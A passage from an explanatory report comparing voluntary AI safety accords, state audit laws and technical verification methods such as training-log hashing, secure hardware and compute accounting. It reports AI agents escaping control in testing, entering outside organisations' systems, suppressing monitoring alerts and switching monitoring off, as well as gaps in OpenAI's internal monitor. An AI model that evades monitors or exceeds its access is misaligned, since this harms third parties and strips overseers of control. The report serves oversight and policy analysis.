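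A law also binds companies that have not signed a voluntary agreement. Amazon and Microsoft signed an earlier set of White House commitments in 2023, but they are not among the six signatories of the accord.

Laws are also public, while informal arrangements sometimes aren't. After major AI companies met officials at the White House in August 2026, the government kept the resulting rulebook private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Outsiders can't judge whether a developer meets the criteria without seeing them.

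Some developers have asked for legislation. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, which would adopt much of what the states had passed or were considering. A company that already pays for audits has a commercial reason to want its competitors to pay too. It may also prefer a law whose terms it can easily meet, so developers' support is not evidence that a law is strict.

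The accord's signatories wrote that it might in time make sense to turn the four layers into law. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The report would be due around the start of February 2027, just after the accord's last deadline.

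### Which laws require an audit

Legislators often describe different measures as AI oversight. An audit duty requires a developer to hire someone to check its conduct. A transparency duty requires it to publish its own account, which others may not have checked. A register controls who may work as an auditor but does not require anyone to hire one.

| Law | Whom it binds | Must a developer have an audit? | Timing | Who sees the results | Highest penalty |
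|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Yes, by an independent third party, on compliance with the law's main safety and disclosure duties | Every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | The public, the attorney general and the state emergency agency, with redactions | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
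| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers | No; they must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | From 1 January 2027 | The public sees the developer's own documents | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | The state agency that organises work on standards for verifiers | No | Signed 9 September 2026 | The law does not require a developer to produce an audit report | None for a developer without an audit |
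| California AB 1405 | Anyone who offers or conducts an AI audit | No; auditors must register | Signed 9 September 2026 | The law does not require a developer to produce an audit report | None for a developer without an audit |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | No general audit; developers must evaluate their models and reduce serious risks | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Mainly the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

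Of these, only Illinois requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor to check its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that California and New York law have no equivalent requirement. Advocates pushed for audits in both states, but the provisions were left out of the final laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

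New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 leave most of the checking to outsiders who can read only what the developer publishes. A published framework is still useful because it gives journalists, customers and officials something to compare with the company's behaviour.

The two newer California laws could improve the quality of audits, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency is to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, while AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people from offering or conducting audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, which campaigns for such laws, also reports that Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

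The EU AI Act gives officials more power. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and fines can be far larger than in Illinois. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million. Developers who voluntarily follow the Act's Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties are also expected to use independent external evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they search for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. These evaluators test models but do not check whether the developer kept all its safety promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reasonably groups parts of the EU Act with the California and New York laws, as rules that mostly make developers assess and disclose their own risks.

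### How the Illinois audit would work

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer sets danger thresholds, secures its model weights and manages the risks of using models internally.

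The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". No such standards yet exist for frontier AI as a whole, so the auditor will have to use considerable judgement. MultiState observes that the delay until 2028 leaves about a year and a half to build expertise, which should help.

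The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can insist that the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it.

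Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe the redactions and justify them where it can do so safely. State officials may request the report, but the developer can make the same redactions in their copy. The drafters may have expected officials to see more in some cases, since another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests.

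The main weakness is that the developer writes much of what the auditor will check. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but does not say how much risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore pass the audit with the kind of vague promises that SaferAI found in many published frameworks. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about risk, but a vague promise isn't necessarily false.

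The audit also covers only one section of the law. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor need not check whether the developer reported every incident it should have. The reporting duty is itself narrow, and most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The rest are cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the Illinois law had applied at the time, Anthropic would probably not have had to report its models' July intrusions, because nobody appears to have been hurt.

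In the four-partner project, the law would cover the lead developer if it were large enough. It would not directly cover the testing contractor or the university, and it would directly cover the cloud provider only if that company trained frontier models of its own. The auditor would assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to make contractors follow the framework. The auditor might find that nobody at the developer is responsible for checking the contractor's network, but the law does not give the auditor a right to enter the contractor's premises.

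The fines are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers, and no more than the estimated cost of an AAL-2 audit, so a developer that skipped its first audit could save enough to cover the fine. Skipping a second audit would be more expensive, and a public lawsuit by the attorney general would probably worry the company more than the fine.

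Critics of state legislation also object that a national company may have to follow a different law in each state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The problem is modest so far, because Illinois borrowed most of its definitions and thresholds from California and New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) shows. Illinois would also accept compliance with a federal standard whose requirements, including independent audits, were at least substantially equivalent to its own, but the accord falls well short of that.

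A law may not last either. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation, according to Mondaq's *New Executive AI Order Mandates Minimally Burdensome Approach By States* (2025). A court or Congress could remove the Illinois audit duty before the first auditor starts work. Voluntary promises sometimes last longer than government orders. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' 2023 commitments to the Biden White House remained in place after the government rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

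### Whether companies kept their earlier promises

Those commitments are the best available evidence on how voluntary promises work. Fifteen companies made them in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report faults, and publish what their models can and can't do.

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One was whether a company gives access to model weights only to staff who need it. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

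The average company scored 53%. OpenAI was highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple was lowest at 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in the abstract but 22.9% in the results. The individual scores it reports fit the 17% figure.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information. A company might protect its weights very well and say nothing, because describing its defences could help a thief. Still, at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the indicators on weight security, so complete silence was probably unnecessary.

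Other features of the scoring made companies look better. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for fairly small steps when a commitment was vague. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

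The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not confirm about half of what the companies had promised. It is much weaker evidence of how many promises the companies broke, and it can't show whether they would have taken the same steps without the promises. It also has no comparison group of companies under a legal duty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory policies work better.

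Their main criticism of the 2023 commitments is that nobody set up a way to monitor them or inform the public about progress. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show success, and that companies report on their progress, perhaps after six months. The accord is better than its predecessor in that it includes an outside auditor and now has dates. But its promise of "robust" controls is as vague as many of the 2023 commitments, and the public may never see the auditor's report. A similar study of the accord in 2028 could easily find the same lack of evidence.

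### California's suit against OpenAI

A state can also act without an audit law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out his two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that this conduct is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

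According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are self-reported incidents, not confirmed attacks on outsiders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

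OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. His reply, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), does not directly answer the charge that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

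Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports. He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities he named would owe $200,000. The court could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum, but the court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalty.

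The suit suggests that voluntary promises may have some legal force. If a company announces that it has met the accord when it hasn't, a state could argue that the announcement misled the public. This gives companies a reason to be honest, but also a reason to promise less and describe their safeguards more vaguely. Such suits also usually come after the damage. Bonta filed his four months after the attack, which an auditor might have prevented by examining the test environment in June.

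If the court orders the changes he wants, opponents of new legislation can argue that existing law covers unsafe testing. If it dismisses the case because no rule required better safeguards, the argument for a specific law will be stronger.

### What would show which side is right

The accord's deadlines are an early and fairly easy test of voluntary audits. The case for such audits would gain much more if an auditor reported a serious fault, and the company delayed a release until it had fixed the fault and hired the same auditor again the next year. The case would lose most of its force if a signatory dropped an auditor after a bad report and suffered no consequences. Outsiders could recognise either outcome only if the companies published more than the accord requires.

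The case for audits required by law depends on what happens in Illinois from 2028. Most of the accord's signatories are probably large enough for the law to cover them, so it should be possible to compare a company's voluntary audit in 2027 with its compulsory one a year later. The law will have been useful if the compulsory audits reveal serious faults that the earlier ones missed, or if developers that never signed the accord turn out to be much less careful. It will have added mostly paperwork if nearly every report finds "substantial compliance" with a vague framework and the developer has blacked out the reasons.

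Voluntary and compulsory audits will be hard to compare fairly. Companies that expect a compulsory audit in 2028 have a reason to find and fix their faults in 2027, so a good voluntary record that year might be partly due to the law.

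## The case for technical proof between partners who do not trust each other

A legislature can require a developer to hire an auditor only if it has power over that developer. Illinois can fine a US company, but it can't send anyone into a laboratory in China. Suppose a US developer and a Chinese developer each agree to test a model for dangerous abilities if they train it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Each side fears that the other may lie about what it trained and that inspectors may steal model weights or training methods. Rival companies in the same country have milder versions of these fears.

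Advocates of technical proof want evidence that either side can check without trusting the other. Ideally, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a scheme would show one actor that another is following the agreed rules while both keep their most important secrets. The initiative's main study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), covers five families of possible agreements. According to IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the study, its assumptions about technology and politics are deliberately pessimistic. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) makes the same case for firms as for states.

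Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the most detail on how the methods would work. They divide the problem into four questions: whether the declared models and outputs came from the declared work, whether those models and outputs have the required properties, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether anyone has an undeclared data centre. They think states could eventually answer all four with several independent methods, but that many of these methods have yet to be built or stress-tested. An audit at AAL-4, the highest assurance level, would need several of the same methods.

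In the table, the verifier is whoever checks the developer's claim.

| Method | What it can prove | What it assumes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic commitments to logs | Nobody changed a record after a certain date | The record was true to begin with | Ordinary software can do it for logs |
| Re-running samples of training | The declared code and data give the declared result, in the parts sampled | The developer could not predict the sample | Works on small models |
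| Audits inside secure hardware | A particular model got a particular score on a particular test | The hardware's maker is honest and competent | On sale, but hard for rival states to trust |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A stated mathematical property of secret weights or training steps | Somebody can write the property as a formula | Small models, or parts of models |
| Compute accounting | Known chips did no large undeclared job | Honest meters and a good estimate of efficiency | Early tests on single chips |
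| Chip registers | Who holds each chip, and where | Nobody diverts chips, and the register includes old ones | Proposals only, though few firms make the chips |
| On-chip records | What each chip ran | Nobody tampered with the chip | Needs research, and perhaps new chips |
| Site inspection | Chips, meters and seals are as declared | Inspectors can see the whole site | Long practice in nuclear arms control |
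| Reports by staff | Anything that staff know | Somebody who knows will talk, or will lie badly | Could start soon, with unknown reliability |

### Fixing the record before anyone asks for it

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A developer can therefore give the verifier a hash of its training log every evening and keep the log secret. If the verifier later asks for one entry, the developer reveals it, and the verifier checks it against the hash.

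*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an early proposal of this kind for neural networks, uses a hash tree. The tree combines many hashes into one, so a developer can reveal one entry without revealing the rest.

Hashing a log prevents a developer from changing it later, but does not show that the log is true. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a scheme for checking fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced, warns that a valid hash alone doesn't certify that anyone did the work. A developer could still hash a false log, but it would have to write that log before it knew what the verifier would ask.

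*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes applying the idea to all data entering or leaving a data centre. A device on the site's outside connections hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment transmits, so neither has to trust the other's processors. The developer stores the traffic, and the verifier later requests random pieces, which go to a secure facility for checking.

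If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks catch a false one with 96% probability, regardless of the amount of traffic. This is a small burden for a large data centre. However, nobody has built the device the scheme needs, and the scheme works only if information has no other way out of the building.

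### Re-running samples of a training run

To find out whether a log is true, the verifier can repeat some of the work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that developers keep a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints of the weights. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats only some segments. In *SciCheck* (2026), the procedure is roughly this:

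1. The developer divides the run into segments and commits to the checkpoints with a hash tree.
2. A random draw then selects segments. The randomness comes from something that did not exist when the developer made the commitment, such as the next block of a public blockchain.
3. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats the training steps on the declared data, and measures how far the result is from the committed weights.

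Sampling is much better at catching large falsifications than small ones. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 100. If ten segments are false, the verifier has about a 65% chance of drawing at least one of them. If one is false, the chance is 10%. A single false segment can matter, because a few training examples may be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

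As *Hawkeye* (2026) explains, an auditor who repeats a computation may not get exactly the same result, even if the original was correct. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips use different orders. The auditor can allow a small difference, but a dishonest partner can try to keep its changes small enough to fall within it.

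In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) at the company Gensyn trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) using software that fixes the order of every sum. Anyone can therefore repeat any step on one ordinary machine and get the same result to the last bit. No single auditor could repeat the whole run that way, so many auditors would each certify some steps. Fixing the order slows training somewhat, because chips can no longer add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and a frontier developer might not accept the delay. Gensyn also published its data and code, which rival developers would not do.

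Rivals would need a neutral place for the re-runs. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster", in which the verifier supplies and secures the computers while the developer controls what information leaves the building.

A developer could also cheat by inventing a transcript of training that never took place. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents two defences. The developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training, which makes it harder to arrange data to reach a chosen result. The verifier also checks whether each checkpoint has temporarily memorised the data it was last trained on, as a real checkpoint tends to. The paper's tests caught all the attacks then known from earlier work.

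Baker and colleagues caution that such defences rest on rules of thumb with little experimental support. A random data order also doesn't suit training in which the model generates its own data as it goes, as in much reinforcement learning. This is a serious gap, since the run METR is examining at OpenAI is of that type.

### Audits inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) used one to let an auditor test a secret model with secret questions. The processor first sends both sides an attestation of the software it has loaded, so they can confirm it is the agreed program. The auditor then sends its questions and the developer sends its model, both encrypted. The processor runs the test and publishes the score, with a second attestation that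 ties the score to hashes of the model and the test. A customer can later demand an attestation that the answers it receives come from the tested model.

Technical proof would be useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose reported testing pact covers only commercial models. Each could test the other's unreleased models without seeing the weights or revealing its test questions.

The prototype was slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small model with 8 billion parameters, on an ordinary processor and produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. The paper's text gives the increase as 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ordinary processor with the secure mode switched off. Compression also lowered the score on a general knowledge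 test, from 58.9% of questions correct for the full version to 51.4% for the audited one, so an attested score for a compressed model may not describe the one that customers use.

Newer hardware has overcome most of these limits. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that NVIDIA's secure mode adds less than 7% overhead for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Schnabl and colleagues wrote that secure GPUs could not yet work together on a larger model, but NVIDIA's Blackwell generation extends encryption and attestation to systems with several GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). However, customers can't yet benefit much. None of the four vendors examined in *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to oversee deployed models, offered GPU attestation through its API.

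Everyone still has to trust the hardware's maker. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, and Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. A Chinese developer would also wonder whether a US chip company had left a backdoor for US intelligence. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe, but then one broken processor would be enough to leak the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a treaty's verification body needs substantially different things from such hardware than a domestic regulator does.

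### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. It doesn't depend on a chip maker's honesty. A developer could in principle use one to prove that a model scored below a danger threshold without showing anyone the weights.

In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor specifies what to measure but chooses the test text only after the developer has committed to its weights, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. Producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, while checking it took less than half a second. These times are for the operations the system covers, which may not include everything a model does. The proof establishes that the finished weights have a certain property, but it doesn't cover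 the training steps that produced them.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers training steps, but only for small add-ons to an existing model. Each step took about 17 or 31 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the add-on. At the faster rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 47 hours. A laptop could check the final proof in 181 milliseconds, which is fast enough for any partner, but producing the proofs still takes too long for full-scale training.

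### A compute account with a gap in it

All these methods examine work that the developer has declared. Compute accounting looks for undeclared work by comparing how much computation a set of chips could have done with how much the developer says they did.

Suppose inspectors know that the Chinese developer ran 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the inspectors assume 40% utilisation, meaning that 40% of this maximum went into useful work. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the estimate is:

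10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

The developer declared 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which leaves about 2.4 × 10²⁴, or 23% of the estimate, unexplained. That much work would occupy about 2,300 of the chips for the whole month, or all of them for a week. It could also change whether the agreement requires a test. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations is under the limit and needs no test, but a model trained with all the operations in the estimate would be over it.

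The whole gap depends on the inspectors' assumption of 40% utilisation. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and that training commonly reaches about 50%.

| True utilisation | Total work done | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | Almost none |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 23% |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10²⁵ | 38% |

The developer might be hiding a large job, or its engineers might just have written slow software. The best way to find out is for inspectors to time a sample of the declared training on the same type of chip, connected in the same way. If the sample reaches only 31%, the gap disappears, but if it reaches 40%, the developer has to explain why its own machines were slower. A small test cluster may run faster than a large one because fewer chips have to wait for each other, so a supervised hour on the developer's own cluster would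 be better evidence.

The inspectors should also ask what the developer counted. Chips often calculate a result twice because this is quicker than storing it. If the declaration counts repeated calculations only once, and the chips did about 1.3 operations for each one declared, the developer could have declared the work honestly and still run the chips at 40% utilisation.

Checkpoint dates and power readings would help too. At 40% utilisation, the declared run should have taken about 23 days. If the developer committed to its last checkpoint on day 23 and the chips kept drawing full power for another week, it would have to explain what they were doing that week. Checkpoints spread evenly over the month would be consistent with a slow run, but also with a normal run on 7,700 chips and a secret one on the other 2,300. A power meter on each rack of computers could distinguish between these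 cases, because the declared and secret runs would probably draw power in different patterns.

A developer with something to hide has a reason to claim that its runs were inefficient. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the verifier assume an efficient run and, if necessary, help honest developers reach that efficiency. They also warn that a developer could declare work it never did to account for hours it spent on something else.

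### Reading a chip's power supply

Utilisation would matter less if the verifier could tell from outside what a chip was doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) used the power draw of one NVIDIA H200 chip to distinguish training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Disguising the work made this harder. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that one disguise cut detection to between 48% and 88% in the study by Gargiulo and a colleague, and that a second test raised it to at least 98%.

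Kimpson instead recorded the electric current drawn by an H200 while it did only permitted work, and set an alarm for anything that looked different. The verifier needs no examples of cheating, so it doesn't have to guess how hidden training would be disguised. The alarm flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. When he hid training in short bursts among permitted work, it caught all 188 bursts, usually within about three seconds.

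There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip produced false alarms this often, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. A verifier would have to combine the readings and investigate only when many chips looked wrong together.

The method also depends on an honest reference recording. Adding 18 five-second periods of training to the 340 that set the alarm's threshold made the alarm miss one of the disguised runs completely, with no sign that anything was wrong. The developer could do this by slipping 90 seconds of training into a recording of less than half an hour, so an inspector should control the chip during the recording. The experiment used one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson did not test an opponent who adapts to the detector. Amodo Design, which hosted the chip, advocates such tools in *AI Verification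 is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

A single power meter for a whole site would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores this approach, but only with simulated power readings.

### Registers, inspectors and staff

A compute account is only as reliable as the chip count it is based on. A register would record each AI chip's owner and location from the factory until its destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that this is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

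On-chip records would go further, since each chip would sign a certificate of the code and data it ran. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method, but that today's chips are probably not secure enough. Flaws in a chip's design usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Some designs would also make chips block forbidden work. Whoever controlled that function could switch off a rival's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

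Inspectors are the more traditional option, and seven of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include them. At the developer's data centre, they would compare the chips with the register, read sealed power meters, and look for hidden rooms, unlisted power cables and unmetered generators. Nuclear inspections offer a model for protecting secrets. The host's staff accompany the inspectors everywhere, and a data centre's owner could take apart a random sample of the inspectors' measuring devices to check for spying equipment.

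Large projects also involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Under one plan from Baker and colleagues, the developer would regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the verifier has secured. The verifier would show them parts of the developer's declaration and ask whether those parts match what they know. Since many employees would visit, the developer couldn't tell who had reported something. The plan could fail if the developer confines the secret project to a few loyal people, which becomes easier as AI does more of the work.

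Inspectors and interviews don't need new technology, so the two developers could use both if they had to begin next month. They could also hash their logs daily and perhaps re-run a few samples of training. Most of the other methods would have to wait.

### Hidden sites and tampered hardware

The strongest objection to technical proof is that a cheat would use an undeclared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most sites with the equivalent of at least 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips (about 10 megawatts) if nobody tries to hide them. The main clue in satellite images is the cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips it looks like that on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

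The developer in the worked example had 10,000 chips. A hidden site of the same size could do another 10²⁵ operations every month, so inspectors could fully resolve the 23% gap and still miss a forbidden model. Splitting the training across many small sites would make the training even harder to find.

A register would help mainly with chips not yet made. Of 20.2 million existing AI chips, researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. For existing chips, the verifier would therefore have to rely largely on staff and intelligence agencies. This makes technical proof much stronger between companies whose data centres are public knowledge than between states that can hide a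 data centre.

Tampered hardware is a more manageable problem. A state could alter a chip so that it signs false records, and a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found no single technique that gives enough assurance against such an opponent. Partners can rely less on the chip by using meters and network devices outside it, which are simpler. Both sides can inspect the design of these devices and take samples apart. The devices can still be wrong, but a cheating state would have to make several of them give false but consistent readings, and each extra deception would probably involve more people who might report it.

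### Correct proofs of unsafe work

A proof can be sound and still give little information about safety. If the Chinese developer proves that it used 8 × 10²⁴ operations on the declared data, the US developer knows that the model is under the limit, but not whether it can help somebody build a weapon. The limit may also be too high, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Baker and colleagues accept that somebody still has to work out whether a technical rule achieves its purpose.

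Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can cover test results as well as training, but they can't improve a bad test. In the trial by Schnabl and colleagues, the model gave toxic replies in 2.4% of cases on one set of prompts. An attestation makes that number very hard to fake, but it doesn't show how the model responds to prompts outside that set, or whether 2.4% is acceptable.

Attestation would not necessarily catch an honest mistake. If Anthropic and Irregular had run their cybersecurity exercises inside secure hardware, attestation could have confirmed that the machines had loaded exactly the software both companies intended. The machines might still have been connected to the internet, because neither company knew the set-up was wrong.

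## What audit evidence can and cannot establish

Whichever design the partners choose, how much audit evidence can establish depends mainly on the claim being checked. An auditor can find out in an hour whether the testing contractor has a written procedure for keeping its machines offline, but could spend a year studying the lead developer's model and still be unsure whether it could help somebody make a weapon.

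The table sorts the claims a partner is likely to make. Some entries follow Brundage and colleagues' account of what an audit at each assurance level can detect.

| Claim | Evidence | Access needed | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A procedure exists | The document, its date, and the name of the person in charge | Internal documents | Staff may ignore it |
| Staff followed the procedure | A random sample of logs and release records; interviews | The full list of records, and the right to choose from it | Breaches outside the sample; missing or false records |
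| A security control works | Attempts to defeat it; a list of the machines it covers | The working system, its settings and preferably its code | Attacks nobody tried; later changes |
| A model lacks a dangerous ability | Failed attempts by skilled testers, with safeguards off and after extra training | A version without safeguards, the right to fine-tune it, and several weeks | Better prompts, tools or training might bring the ability out |
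| A model behaves as intended | Varied test conversations, logs of real use, training data, study of the model's internals | Written reasoning and logs at least, preferably the weights | Behaviour that appears only in rare situations |
| No undisclosed work took place | Compute accounting, inspections, reports by staff | Records of all chips, power and network traffic | Hidden sites; tampered meters |
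| People consented to the use of their data | Consent forms matched to the data; conversations with some of the people | The forms, and a way to contact the people | Whether they understood what they signed |
| Annotators were fairly treated | Contracts, pay records, complaints, private interviews | The contractor's payroll and workers | Workers' fear of losing work; unlisted subcontractors |

A security control can work well on the activity it covers and still leave other activity unchecked. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research estimated that the monitoring system could check only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They also found two settings that could switch monitoring off for new agents. An auditor who only tested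 whether the monitor flagged suspicious transcripts would have missed both problems.

The auditor has to talk to people to check compliance with the ethics duties. Even if the university laboratory has a signed consent form for every transcript, someone must read the forms to see whether they allow a company to train a commercial model on the transcripts, and only the patients can say what they thought they were agreeing to. If the laboratory chooses which patients the auditor phones, it may choose those who seemed happiest about the project.

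When a contractor hires annotators to label examples or grade a model's answers for training, its pay records can show whether it paid them the agreed rate, but not whether a supervisor told them to report eight hours after they had worked eleven. Annotators who want more assignments have a reason to keep quiet. The auditor should therefore choose whom to interview, meet them away from their supervisors and include some former annotators.

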